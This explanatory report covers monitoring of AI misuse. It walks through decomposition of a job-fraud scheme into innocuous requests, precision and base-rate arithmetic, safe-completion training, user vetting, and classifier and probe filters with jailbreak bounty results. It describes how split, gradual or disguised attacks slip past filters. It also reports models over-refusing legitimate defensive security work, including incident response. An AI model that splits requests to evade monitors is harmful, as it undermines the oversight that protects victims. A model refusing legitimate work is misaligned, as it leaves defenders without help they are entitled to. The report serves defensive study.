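# Recognising Malicious Intent Spread Across Many Steps: What Monitoring of AI Inputs and Outputs Can and Cannot Catch

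## What misuse monitoring looks at and how it is scored

Misuse monitoring is the practice of reading what people send to an AI system, and what the system answers or does, to find people who use it to cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, both do this, and organisations whose staff use such models can do it too. A monitor is a separate system or a person that reads the activity and flags or blocks what looks harmful. An input filter is a monitor that reads what goes into the model, and an output filter is one that reads what comes out. An open request for help with a crime is much easier for a monitor to detect than the same request split into small, ordinary-looking pieces.

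### A fraudulent job applicant

Suppose a person applies for a remote programming job under a false identity. They ask a model for a cover letter and, a few days later, for good answers to likely interview questions. Once they have the job, they keep asking for help with the code and with messages to colleagues. Honest people often make requests like these. The applicant's false identity and the combined purpose of the requests make this fraud, but no single request has to reveal either.

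OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes accounts used to produce résumés and cover letters tailored to particular job listings, answer technical and behavioural interview questions, and, once the "applicants" appeared to have found work, write code and message coworkers. Some requests were more suspicious than a cover letter, such as those for stories to explain the operators' odd behaviour at work. OpenAI banned dozens of accounts and noted that the activity resembled publicly reported schemes linked to North Korea. The fraud has continued. Salivio (2026), in *North Korean-linked fraud targets 1,100 remote jobs*, reports that the security company Recorded Future traced one operation with at least 22 invented personas, which sent out as many as 60 applications a day.

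A request is one message or instruction to the model, including any attachments. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, after which the system normally starts afresh. An account is the identity under which the provider (the company that runs the model) records a customer's sessions. The applicant's cover letter, interview and first month at work could be spread over anywhere from three sessions to three hundred, on one or more accounts.

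Decomposition means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look ordinary and combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the job fraud. The whole task X is to secure a remote job under a fake identity, and the pieces x₁ to xₙ are requests for cover letters and interview answers. The attacker combines the model's answers elsewhere, so the assembled product may never pass through the provider's systems, where it could be monitored. Decomposition does not require cunning, because getting and keeping a job comes in stages anyway. A fraudster who asks for help as the need arises will make much the same requests as one who plans them.

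Monitors differ in how much of that trail they use. A stateless monitor judges the current request alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier activity. That can include previous messages in the session, past sessions on the same account, or sessions on other people's accounts, and papers differ on which of these make a monitor stateful. The "standard monitor" in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reads everything in the current session and nothing outside it. Such a monitor could read the applicant's entire interview rehearsal but would miss the cover letter if it was written in another session.

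### Intent, capability and harm in progress

Three questions about misuse require different evidence, though people often conflate them: whether the user means harm, whether the answers enable harm, and whether the system is doing harm now.

Intent is what the user means to do with the answers, and the text of a request may or may not show it. In the job fraud, intent was hard to infer from the requests. In its August threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2025) sorted the fraudsters' use of Claude by topic and found that 61% was front-end web development, 26% general programming, 10% interview preparation and 3% back-end development. About 80% of the use was consistent with holding down a job. The report's sample requests include how to use an email program and what an emoticon means. These suggest someone out of their depth, but many honest new employees are too. The security company CrowdStrike,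 which investigated more than 320 such infiltrations in a year, acknowledged in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that an average employee may use these tools in a similar way. Anthropic's investigators found the accounts through public reporting, and then more through intelligence from partners, rather than by starting from the text of the requests.

Capability is what the answers, taken together, enable the user to do, whatever the user intends. It has the advantage that researchers can measure it without guessing at anyone's motives. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues define "misuse uplift" on a set of harmful tasks T as

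Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, safeguarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weak model writes an equally good cover letter, the strong one has added nothing at that step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses "uplift" more loosely, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. By that standard the uplift in the job fraud was large, since the operators seemed unable to write code or correspond professionally without Claude. But a struggling honest programmer gets the same help from the same answers. This is what "dual use" refers to: help that serves legitimate and harmful ends alike.

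Whether an AI system is doing harm now depends on its actions. When a chatbot drafts a cover letter, any harm comes later, when an employer relies on it. An AI agent can do harm directly because it makes tool calls, which are actions outside the conversation such as running a command or sending an email. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or orchestrated the work directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic selected these cases as notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. When an agent does the work, a monitor can look for the harmful act itself without having to infer anything about the user.

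The drawback is that detection can come too late. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 action sequences, distinguishes detection after the fact from "predictive monitoring", in which the monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and must judge where the sequence is heading. Stopping the job applicant before the employer hires them requires this kind of prediction.

Confusing the three questions leads to wrong conclusions. For example, an employer who discovers that a new programmer relies on a model for every task has learned something about capability, but the discovery is not evidence that the programmer is using a false name.

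### Who can watch, and what each sees

The model itself is the closest observer because it sees the whole current session and can refuse or ask a question before anything happens. But it normally starts the next session with no record of the last, so if an applicant opens a new conversation for the interview, the model can't connect it to the earlier one.

The provider has the widest view of AI use. It can compare sessions and accounts, and it holds information that never appears in a prompt, such as how a customer connects. OpenAI's investigators noticed, for instance, that the operators used virtual private networks and remote-access tools. OpenAI's follow-up *Deceptive Employment Scheme* report (June 2025) says that building AI into every step of the fraud probably made the operators more efficient and exposed more of their workflow to the company. Still, a provider sees only its own traffic.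 Both OpenAI and Anthropic found this type of fraud on their systems, and if someone writes applications with one company's model and code with another's, each company sees only part of the activity. A provider also cannot see what happens off its platform. OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that it had visibility into "only a small portion" of the activity and could not assess its impact alone.

The deploying organisation is the one whose staff or products use the model, in this case the employer. It gets involved late, because the applicant wrote the cover letter on a private account before the employer had any reason to look. According to Fortune (2025), CrowdStrike found the workers using chatbots to answer Slack messages and draft emails. The employer's systems may therefore hold those messages, and the prompts too if the worker used a company account. The employer also has the identity documents,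 the login records and its interviewers' memory of the video interview, which are probably better evidence of this fraud than any prompt.

### Recall, false positives and precision

Suppose a provider runs a monitor over a batch of sessions, and somebody later establishes which were malicious. Recall is the share of malicious sessions that the monitor flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flagged. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that were malicious. Low recall leaves employers unprotected, while low precision gets honest applicants' accounts blocked and wastes reviewers' time.

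Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and a monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 80 of the malicious sessions and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Only 80 of the 10,079 flagged sessions are malicious, so precision is about 0.8%.

The culprit is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are malicious. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of phishing websites, gives the general formula:

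precision = R·r / (R·r + F·(1 − r)),

where R is recall, F the false-positive rate and r the base rate. For a fixed monitor R and F do not depend on the base rate, so precision can collapse while the monitor stays exactly as good as it was. The same monitor gives these results on 1,000,000 sessions:

| Malicious sessions | Malicious sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
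| 100 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 44.7% |
| 80,000 | 64,000 | 9,200 | 87.4% |

In the top row, improving recall to catch all 100 malicious sessions would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 7.4%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 12,500 harmless sessions. Plain accuracy, the share of all sessions judged correctly, is misleading here because this monitor scores 99.0%, while one that never flags anything scores 99.99%.

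Computer security researchers have faced the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. His example was a small site with a couple of dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% at the same false-positive rate reduced that share only to 58%. With full recall but a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms were real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such systems can do.

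He also worried that the people answering the alarms would stop trusting them. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested to him that most would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. He acknowledged that he had no experiments from computer security. He did not expect the problem to ease over time, since faster computers would produce more log data without a matching rise in attacks. Growth in ordinary AI use should have a similar effect.

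An AI monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how many queries are malicious, which nobody knows well. *PreAct-Bench* assumes 8%, citing studies of chatbot traffic from 2023 and 2024. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and clears 90% of benign ones has a precision of 44%. *PreAct-Bench* also scored several models at the same base rate on its own task, which concerns misconduct by AI agents, though it acknowledges that 8% is only a proxy there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the bad sequences. Google's Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two-thirds of its flags were wrong. No model met the paper's lenient bar of at most 25% missed and at least 70% precision. For one specific crime, such as job fraud, the base rate is presumably far below 8%, so precision would be lower.

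Because the base rate of attacks is uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates and stating which rate each figure assumes. In its worked example, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has 47.6% precision when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, the rate of wrongful interruptions must also fall about tenfold to keep precision at that level. Checking only high-value decisions raises precision, because attacks make up a larger share of them. A milder response makes lower precision acceptable. For example, phoning a customer before a large transfer is tolerable at a precision that would make blocking routine calls unacceptable.

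### What a single score leaves out

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUC, the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not require choosing a threshold. But it does not change with the base rate, so every row of the table above could have the same AUC.

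Two monitors with the same AUC can also perform very differently at the very low false-positive rates that matter in practice. If one monitor ranks 95% of harmful sessions above every harmless one and the remaining 5% below them all, its AUC is 0.95 and it can reach 95% recall with no false alarms. If another ranks every harmful session above 95% of the harmless ones but below the other 5%, its AUC is also 0.95, but it catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate. On the million sessions, it would have to flag about 50,000 harmless ones before reaching the first harmful one.

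The unit of counting matters as much as the choice of score. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their stateful monitor on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, while a monitor limited to single sessions caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. These recall figures count whole campaigns, and a campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests. If a monitor flagged one of the job applicant's 300 sessions, its recall would be 100% counted by campaign but 0.3% counted by session. The false-positive rate counts conversations, so in a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 harmless ones are interrupted. Because the recall and false-positive figures use different units, they cannot be put directly into the precision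 formula.

All of these scores require knowing the right answer for every case. Researchers know it for a test set because they planted the attacks, but nobody has a list of the fraudsters a monitor missed in live traffic. Recall there is largely guesswork, and evidence about precision comes mostly from people who complain. Anthropic (2026) reports on its *Transparency Hub* that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but that is a poor estimate of how often the bans were wrong. The bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and the people who appeal are not a random sample. A wrongly banned user may just open an account with another company, while a fraudster has good reason to appeal.

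## Why one request rarely shows what the user intends

Suppose an honest job-seeker and a fraudster ask a model for a cover letter in exactly the same words. A monitor that reads only the text gets identical input both times, so it cannot distinguish the two people, even with a better classifier.

### When requests overlap only partly

A little algebra extends the argument to groups of users whose requests overlap without matching exactly. Let P(x) be the share of malicious requests that have the text x, and Q(x) the share of honest requests that have it. A rule that reads only the text flags x with some probability f(x). Its recall is the sum of f(x)P(x) over all texts and its false-positive rate is the sum of f(x)Q(x), so

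recall − false-positive rate = Σ f(x)·(P(x) − Q(x)).

This gap is widest when the rule flags exactly the texts that are more common among malicious users. Its maximum is the total variation distance between P and Q, which ranges from 0 when the distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose 10% of malicious requests contain something no honest user would write, and the other 90% have the same mix of texts as honest requests. The best possible rule catches the distinctive 10% with no false alarms. If the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the rule also catches 1% of the other malicious requests, raising recall to 10.9%. Its AUC is 0.55. Only information from outside the text could improve these results.

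This limit applies only where malicious and honest requests look alike, and many malicious requests differ from honest ones in wording or detail. Some people state a harmful purpose outright. Others ask for a combination of actions that honest users hardly ever need. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, discuss a request to collect files that probably hold passwords from a company's cloud storage and then delete the activity logs. The security experts who rated it thought that defenders would rarely ask for this. A single detail can also distinguish a request. The same experts considered it fairly common to ask how to make a program start automatically on Windows, but quite uncommon to ask the same about a certain type of network device.

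Better classifiers help when harmful and harmless requests are worded differently. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it, which cut these fallbacks by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because beneficial and harmful work in those fields can look the same. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against.

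### A detection test on single requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, by Brown and colleagues, measured how well a classifier handles decomposed requests. They started from WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge that leading models almost never refuse to answer. They had a model rewrite some of these into harder, more dangerous questions that leading models usually refuse, then broke both kinds of question into smaller pieces. The classifier saw one piece at a time and had to tell whether it came from an acceptable question or a refused one.

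| Requests | AUC off the shelf | AUC after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decomposed | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Overt attempts to evade safeguards | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The classifier was Llama Guard 3 8B, a small open model that labels prompts safe or unsafe. For the second column, the researchers trained it on a fifth of the requests it would judge, and it still ranked the wrong piece as more dangerous in about a quarter of pairs. If decomposed requests divided as neatly as in the example above, into a distinctive share d and a remainder identical to honest traffic, the best rule would have an AUC of (1 + d)/2. An AUC of 0.76 would then mean that about half the pieces could be distinguished from honest traffic.

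Brown and colleagues write of the "impossibility" of detecting misuse from individual prompts, which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. Training helped considerably, and a larger or newer classifier might do better. The comparison was harder than everyday monitoring in that even the acceptable pieces came from questions about hazardous knowledge, but easier in that a real defender would seldom have training examples from the attack it faced. The labels record which question a piece came from, so even a perfect score would not have revealed intent, since a biology student could have sent any of these pieces. The researchers got better results when they judged all of an account's requests together.

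### When helping is worthwhile

A provider still has to do something with a request whose sender it cannot judge. Let p be the probability that the sender is malicious, B the benefit of an answer to an honest user and H the harm a malicious user would do with it. Compared with refusing, helping has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH. This is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

Suppose the cover letter gives an honest applicant 1 unit of benefit but does 20 units of harm if the applicant is a fraudster. Helping then does more harm than good, on average, only if the probability that the asker is a fraudster is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If one asker in 1,000 is a fraudster, answering all 1,000 produces 999 units of benefit and 20 of harm, so the model should help.

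A laboratory procedure for a dangerous pathogen might be worth 100 units to an honest researcher and capable of 10 million units of harm. The threshold then drops to about 1 in 100,000. If one asker in 10,000 is malicious, answering all 10,000 people produces 999,900 units of benefit and 10 million of harm, so the model should refuse, even though 9,999 of the people it turns away are honest. These numbers are invented, but they show why low precision is not always a reason to abandon a monitor. The threshold, B/(B + H), is also the lowest precision at which blocking is worthwhile. For the monitor with 0.8% precision in the previous section, blocking what it flags would be worthwhile if the harm were more than about 125 times the benefit.

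Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the model's cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the true figure was close to 5%, most of the people affected presumably meant no harm.

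Anthropic has since widened this margin and then narrowed it. After Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine coding. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding tool. Part of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though it still may not write exploits for them.

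The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. H, for example, should include only the harm that refusing would prevent. In the Amazon case, Fable 5 had written code to exploit one vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same, so refusing that request would have prevented very little harm.

Splitting a harmful project into many requests creates a worse problem. Suppose the project does 1,000 units of damage and requires 20 answers, each worth 1 unit to an honest user. If the monitor attributes a twentieth of the damage to each answer, the harm per answer, H, is 50, and the monitor refuses only when the probability of malicious intent, p, exceeds about 2%. If p is 1% for each request, the monitor allows all 20. But the project needs every answer, so withholding any one of them would prevent all the damage. If the monitor attributed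 the full 1,000 units to that answer, the threshold would drop to about 0.1% and the monitor would refuse the request.

### What over-blocking costs

Refusals can do damage in computer security, where defenders have to handle the same material as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending live systems in a US competition. All of the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

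The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of those that did not. A follow-up that changed only this part of the request suggests that the mention itself was partly responsible. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to distrust such statements because attackers make them too. That distrust is reasonable, since anyone can type a claim of permission, but it has the perverse effect of making honest defenders worse off when they explain their situation.

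These figures probably overstate the problem today. The three models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) all date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague, generic advice as refusal. But the problem still existed in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI models.

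Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's security team tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading commercial models. The requests included the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards, which Hugging Face says "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", blocked them. A later report from the company, quoted by Fortune, named the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

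Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of a company that sells security products, called this a "safety penalty" and said the refusal delayed the response. In its own disclosure, Hugging Face gives no figure for any delay and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready to run in-house before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the company.

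The case is a nearly pure example of the identical-text problem, because the responders were submitting the attacker's own text. Someone in the middle of a breach also gains far more from an answer than a curious reader does, so B is larger and the model should tolerate a higher p. But the decision rule has a gap here, because the model can't infer B from the text any more reliably than it can infer p.

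### Judging the answer instead of the motive

When a user's intent is ambiguous, a model can judge how much harm its answer could do instead of guessing at the motive. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-5 and calls it "safe completions". Its earlier model o3 had learned to refuse according to the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of that method with two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material. o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

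Safe-completion training first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then scores the model's responses by

reward = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, and so earn nothing. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6, which beats a bare refusal with h = 0.1. For illicit topics, the policy asks whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. If the user openly states a harmful goal, the model should still refuse, even when the information would otherwise be acceptable.

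In the decision rule, this changes B and H but not p. Suppose a full answer has B = 1 and H = 1,000, which gives a threshold of 0.1%. If a general answer keeps 0.7 of the benefit and cuts the harm to 10, the threshold rises to 6.5%, so the provider can help a group with a much larger share of malicious users.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe responses to ambiguous prompts 9 percentage points more often than o3, and it was also more helpful. Those two models differ in many other ways, so a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in their safety training is more informative. Safe-completion training also made the smaller model's answers to ambiguous prompts safer and somewhat more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the two smaller models were about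 equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training was more helpful. On the same prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Newer models still apply the idea unevenly. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts. Each set had a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus rewordings of the ambiguous version that kept its meaning. On average, the models responded safely to every wording in only 53% of the sets. In 21% they responded unsafely every time, and in 25% the outcome depended on the wording, an inconsistency that judging the output should have removed.

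General answers were not reliably safe either. A grading model rated 58% of the high-level answers to ambiguous prompts unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. The figure was 19% when the responding model first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it. The type of answer was left to the models, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. The grader was also least reliable on ambiguous prompts, where its severity scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3. Even so, an overview can reveal the important part of an answer, such as where a system's weak point lies.

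Uppaal and colleagues then showed each model the prompts it had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response would be appropriate. Some models classified the prompts as needing no caution. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often classified them as calling for a limited answer or a refusal. Better recognition of risky requests would not fix failures where the model can already identify the prompt as risky.

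Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, propose a more explicit version of the same approach for cybersecurity. Their experts ignored the stated purpose and rated each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. The first two are used to estimate H, the last two to estimate B, and expertise is relevant to both. A company can then set its own thresholds. But Linder and colleagues rated requests by hand and left automatic rating for later work, and even experienced people disagreed about some requests.

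They also acknowledge that rating requests one at a time misses harm that builds up over many of them. Safe completions have the same weakness. In the job fraud, no individual cover letter or piece of code is dangerous, and making the answers vaguer would only make them less useful to honest applicants. A general answer also doesn't help the incident responder or vaccine researcher who needs the details.

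### Checking who is asking

A provider that knows who such people are can give them the details. Verification that a request comes from a hospital laboratory gives the provider information that the text alone does not. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is available to vetted cybersecurity and life-science users through two verification programmes.

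Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* guide, updated in October 2026, describes three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
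| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for discovering a vulnerability, and must include background checks in its security controls. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. At every level it still prohibits, among other things, extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It warns approved users that the safeguards may still block some legitimate work.

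Vetting lowers p for the people who pass. In the pathogen example, vetting would have to make malicious askers at least ten times rarer before a full answer became worthwhile. That seems achievable for established laboratories, but vetting doesn't help honest people who cannot or do not apply. An independent researcher can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are at penetration testing.

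AI companies also have to verify users before those users need access. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access program" only after the incident, The Record reports. Even a two-day review is slow for a company under attack. Anthropic had a similar problem on June 12, 2026, when US export controls required it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

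Identity checks can also fail. The job fraudsters got hired under false names, and a criminal who can't pass a check may be able to steal the account of someone who passed. Anthropic therefore requires applicants to use multi-factor authentication and to replace access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, even Defense Access will no longer permit long-lived keys.

Verifying a user's identity does not show what they intend. An accredited penetration tester can use the same requests to run an authorised test or to attack a system without its owner's consent. Red-team applicants must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but a dishonest applicant could lie about this. Anthropic also requires everyone in the programme, with some exemptions, to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

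## What input and output filters catch, and what has been proved about their limits

Most people who use a model have never passed an identity check, so providers also run filters that screen the content. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, an input filter can block the request before the model starts to answer. If the request gets through, an output filter checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. Chatbots usually display their answers as they write them, so a filter that waited for the end would often act after the user had already read the harmful part.

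A third kind, the exchange classifier, judges the request first, then repeatedly rereads it together with the answer as the answer grows. This helps when neither reveals much on its own. For example, the answer "Yes, but double the amount" looks harmless to a reader who hasn't seen the question.

### Filters trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an input filter and an output filter that Anthropic developed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each subject, software translates and rewords them, and the researchers train the filters on the results. To cover a new danger,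 they change the list and generate new examples.

After each token (a word or part of a word), the output filter estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer once this estimate passes a threshold. The system around a filter can also fail. During testing, an error let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful attack on the filter itself.

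The researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions. Nobody submitted a technique that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. In a sample of the attempts, 14% succeeded against a model with only its ordinary safety training, 2% against the same model with an input filter, and 0.5% with both input and output filters.

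This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the paid attackers had tested the prototype, not this version. The study showed that filters could resist determined attackers and that they could avoid disrupting ordinary use, but it showed these in two different systems.

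### A cheap filter in front of a costly one

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to combining the two in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing of the 2025 design had found attacks in which the request and the answer each looked harmless when checked separately. The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It cost 50% more to run, so they put a much cheaper filter in front of it.

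In the final system, a first filter that needs little computing scores every exchange as the model writes. Out of 100,000 exchanges, it sends about 5,500 to a second filter, a small language model trained for the job. The system combines the two scores and refuses about 50. If the first filter flags a harmless exchange, the system does some extra computing but does not refuse because of that flag alone, so the company can make the first filter very sensitive. However, harmful exchanges that the first filter misses never reach the second. If the first catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the whole system catches 85.5%.

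| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious flaws found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw is a technique that gets more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The prizes and questions also changed between rounds. The new structure did little to reduce refusals. Its refusal rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older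 design, although they contrast it with the 0.38% from 2025.

The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. Outside experts found some for the two-stage system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

A filter that refuses 0.05% of exchanges can still have low precision. It refuses 50 exchanges in every 100,000, so if one in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon, at most one of those 50 refusals (2%) is correct. By the rule in the previous section, blocking is worthwhile at that precision if the harm is more than about 50 times the benefit of answering an honest request. Weapons that could kill thousands of people easily meet that condition, but most other misuse would not.

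### Reading the model's internal state

The cheap first filter in the final system is a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w·a + b),

where a stands for the activations, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

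A probe has to score every token, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a refusal.

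The probe and the separate language models made different mistakes, so combining them was useful. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions, which is a good reason to have it escalate cases rather than decide them.

Google has also put probes into Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that read only inputs and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Its two-stage system lets a request through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a full language model. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of requests gave a lower error rate than using either Flash or the probe alone. The paper also reports that a combination of the two can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars on these comparisons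 were wide.

The probe they chose for further tests compared with Flash as follows:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long inputs missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
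| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The probe matched a model that needs far more compute on short attacks, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that built up gradually. These were synthetic conversations that eventually became openly malicious, which gave a filter something to detect. A decomposed task may never include an openly malicious turn.

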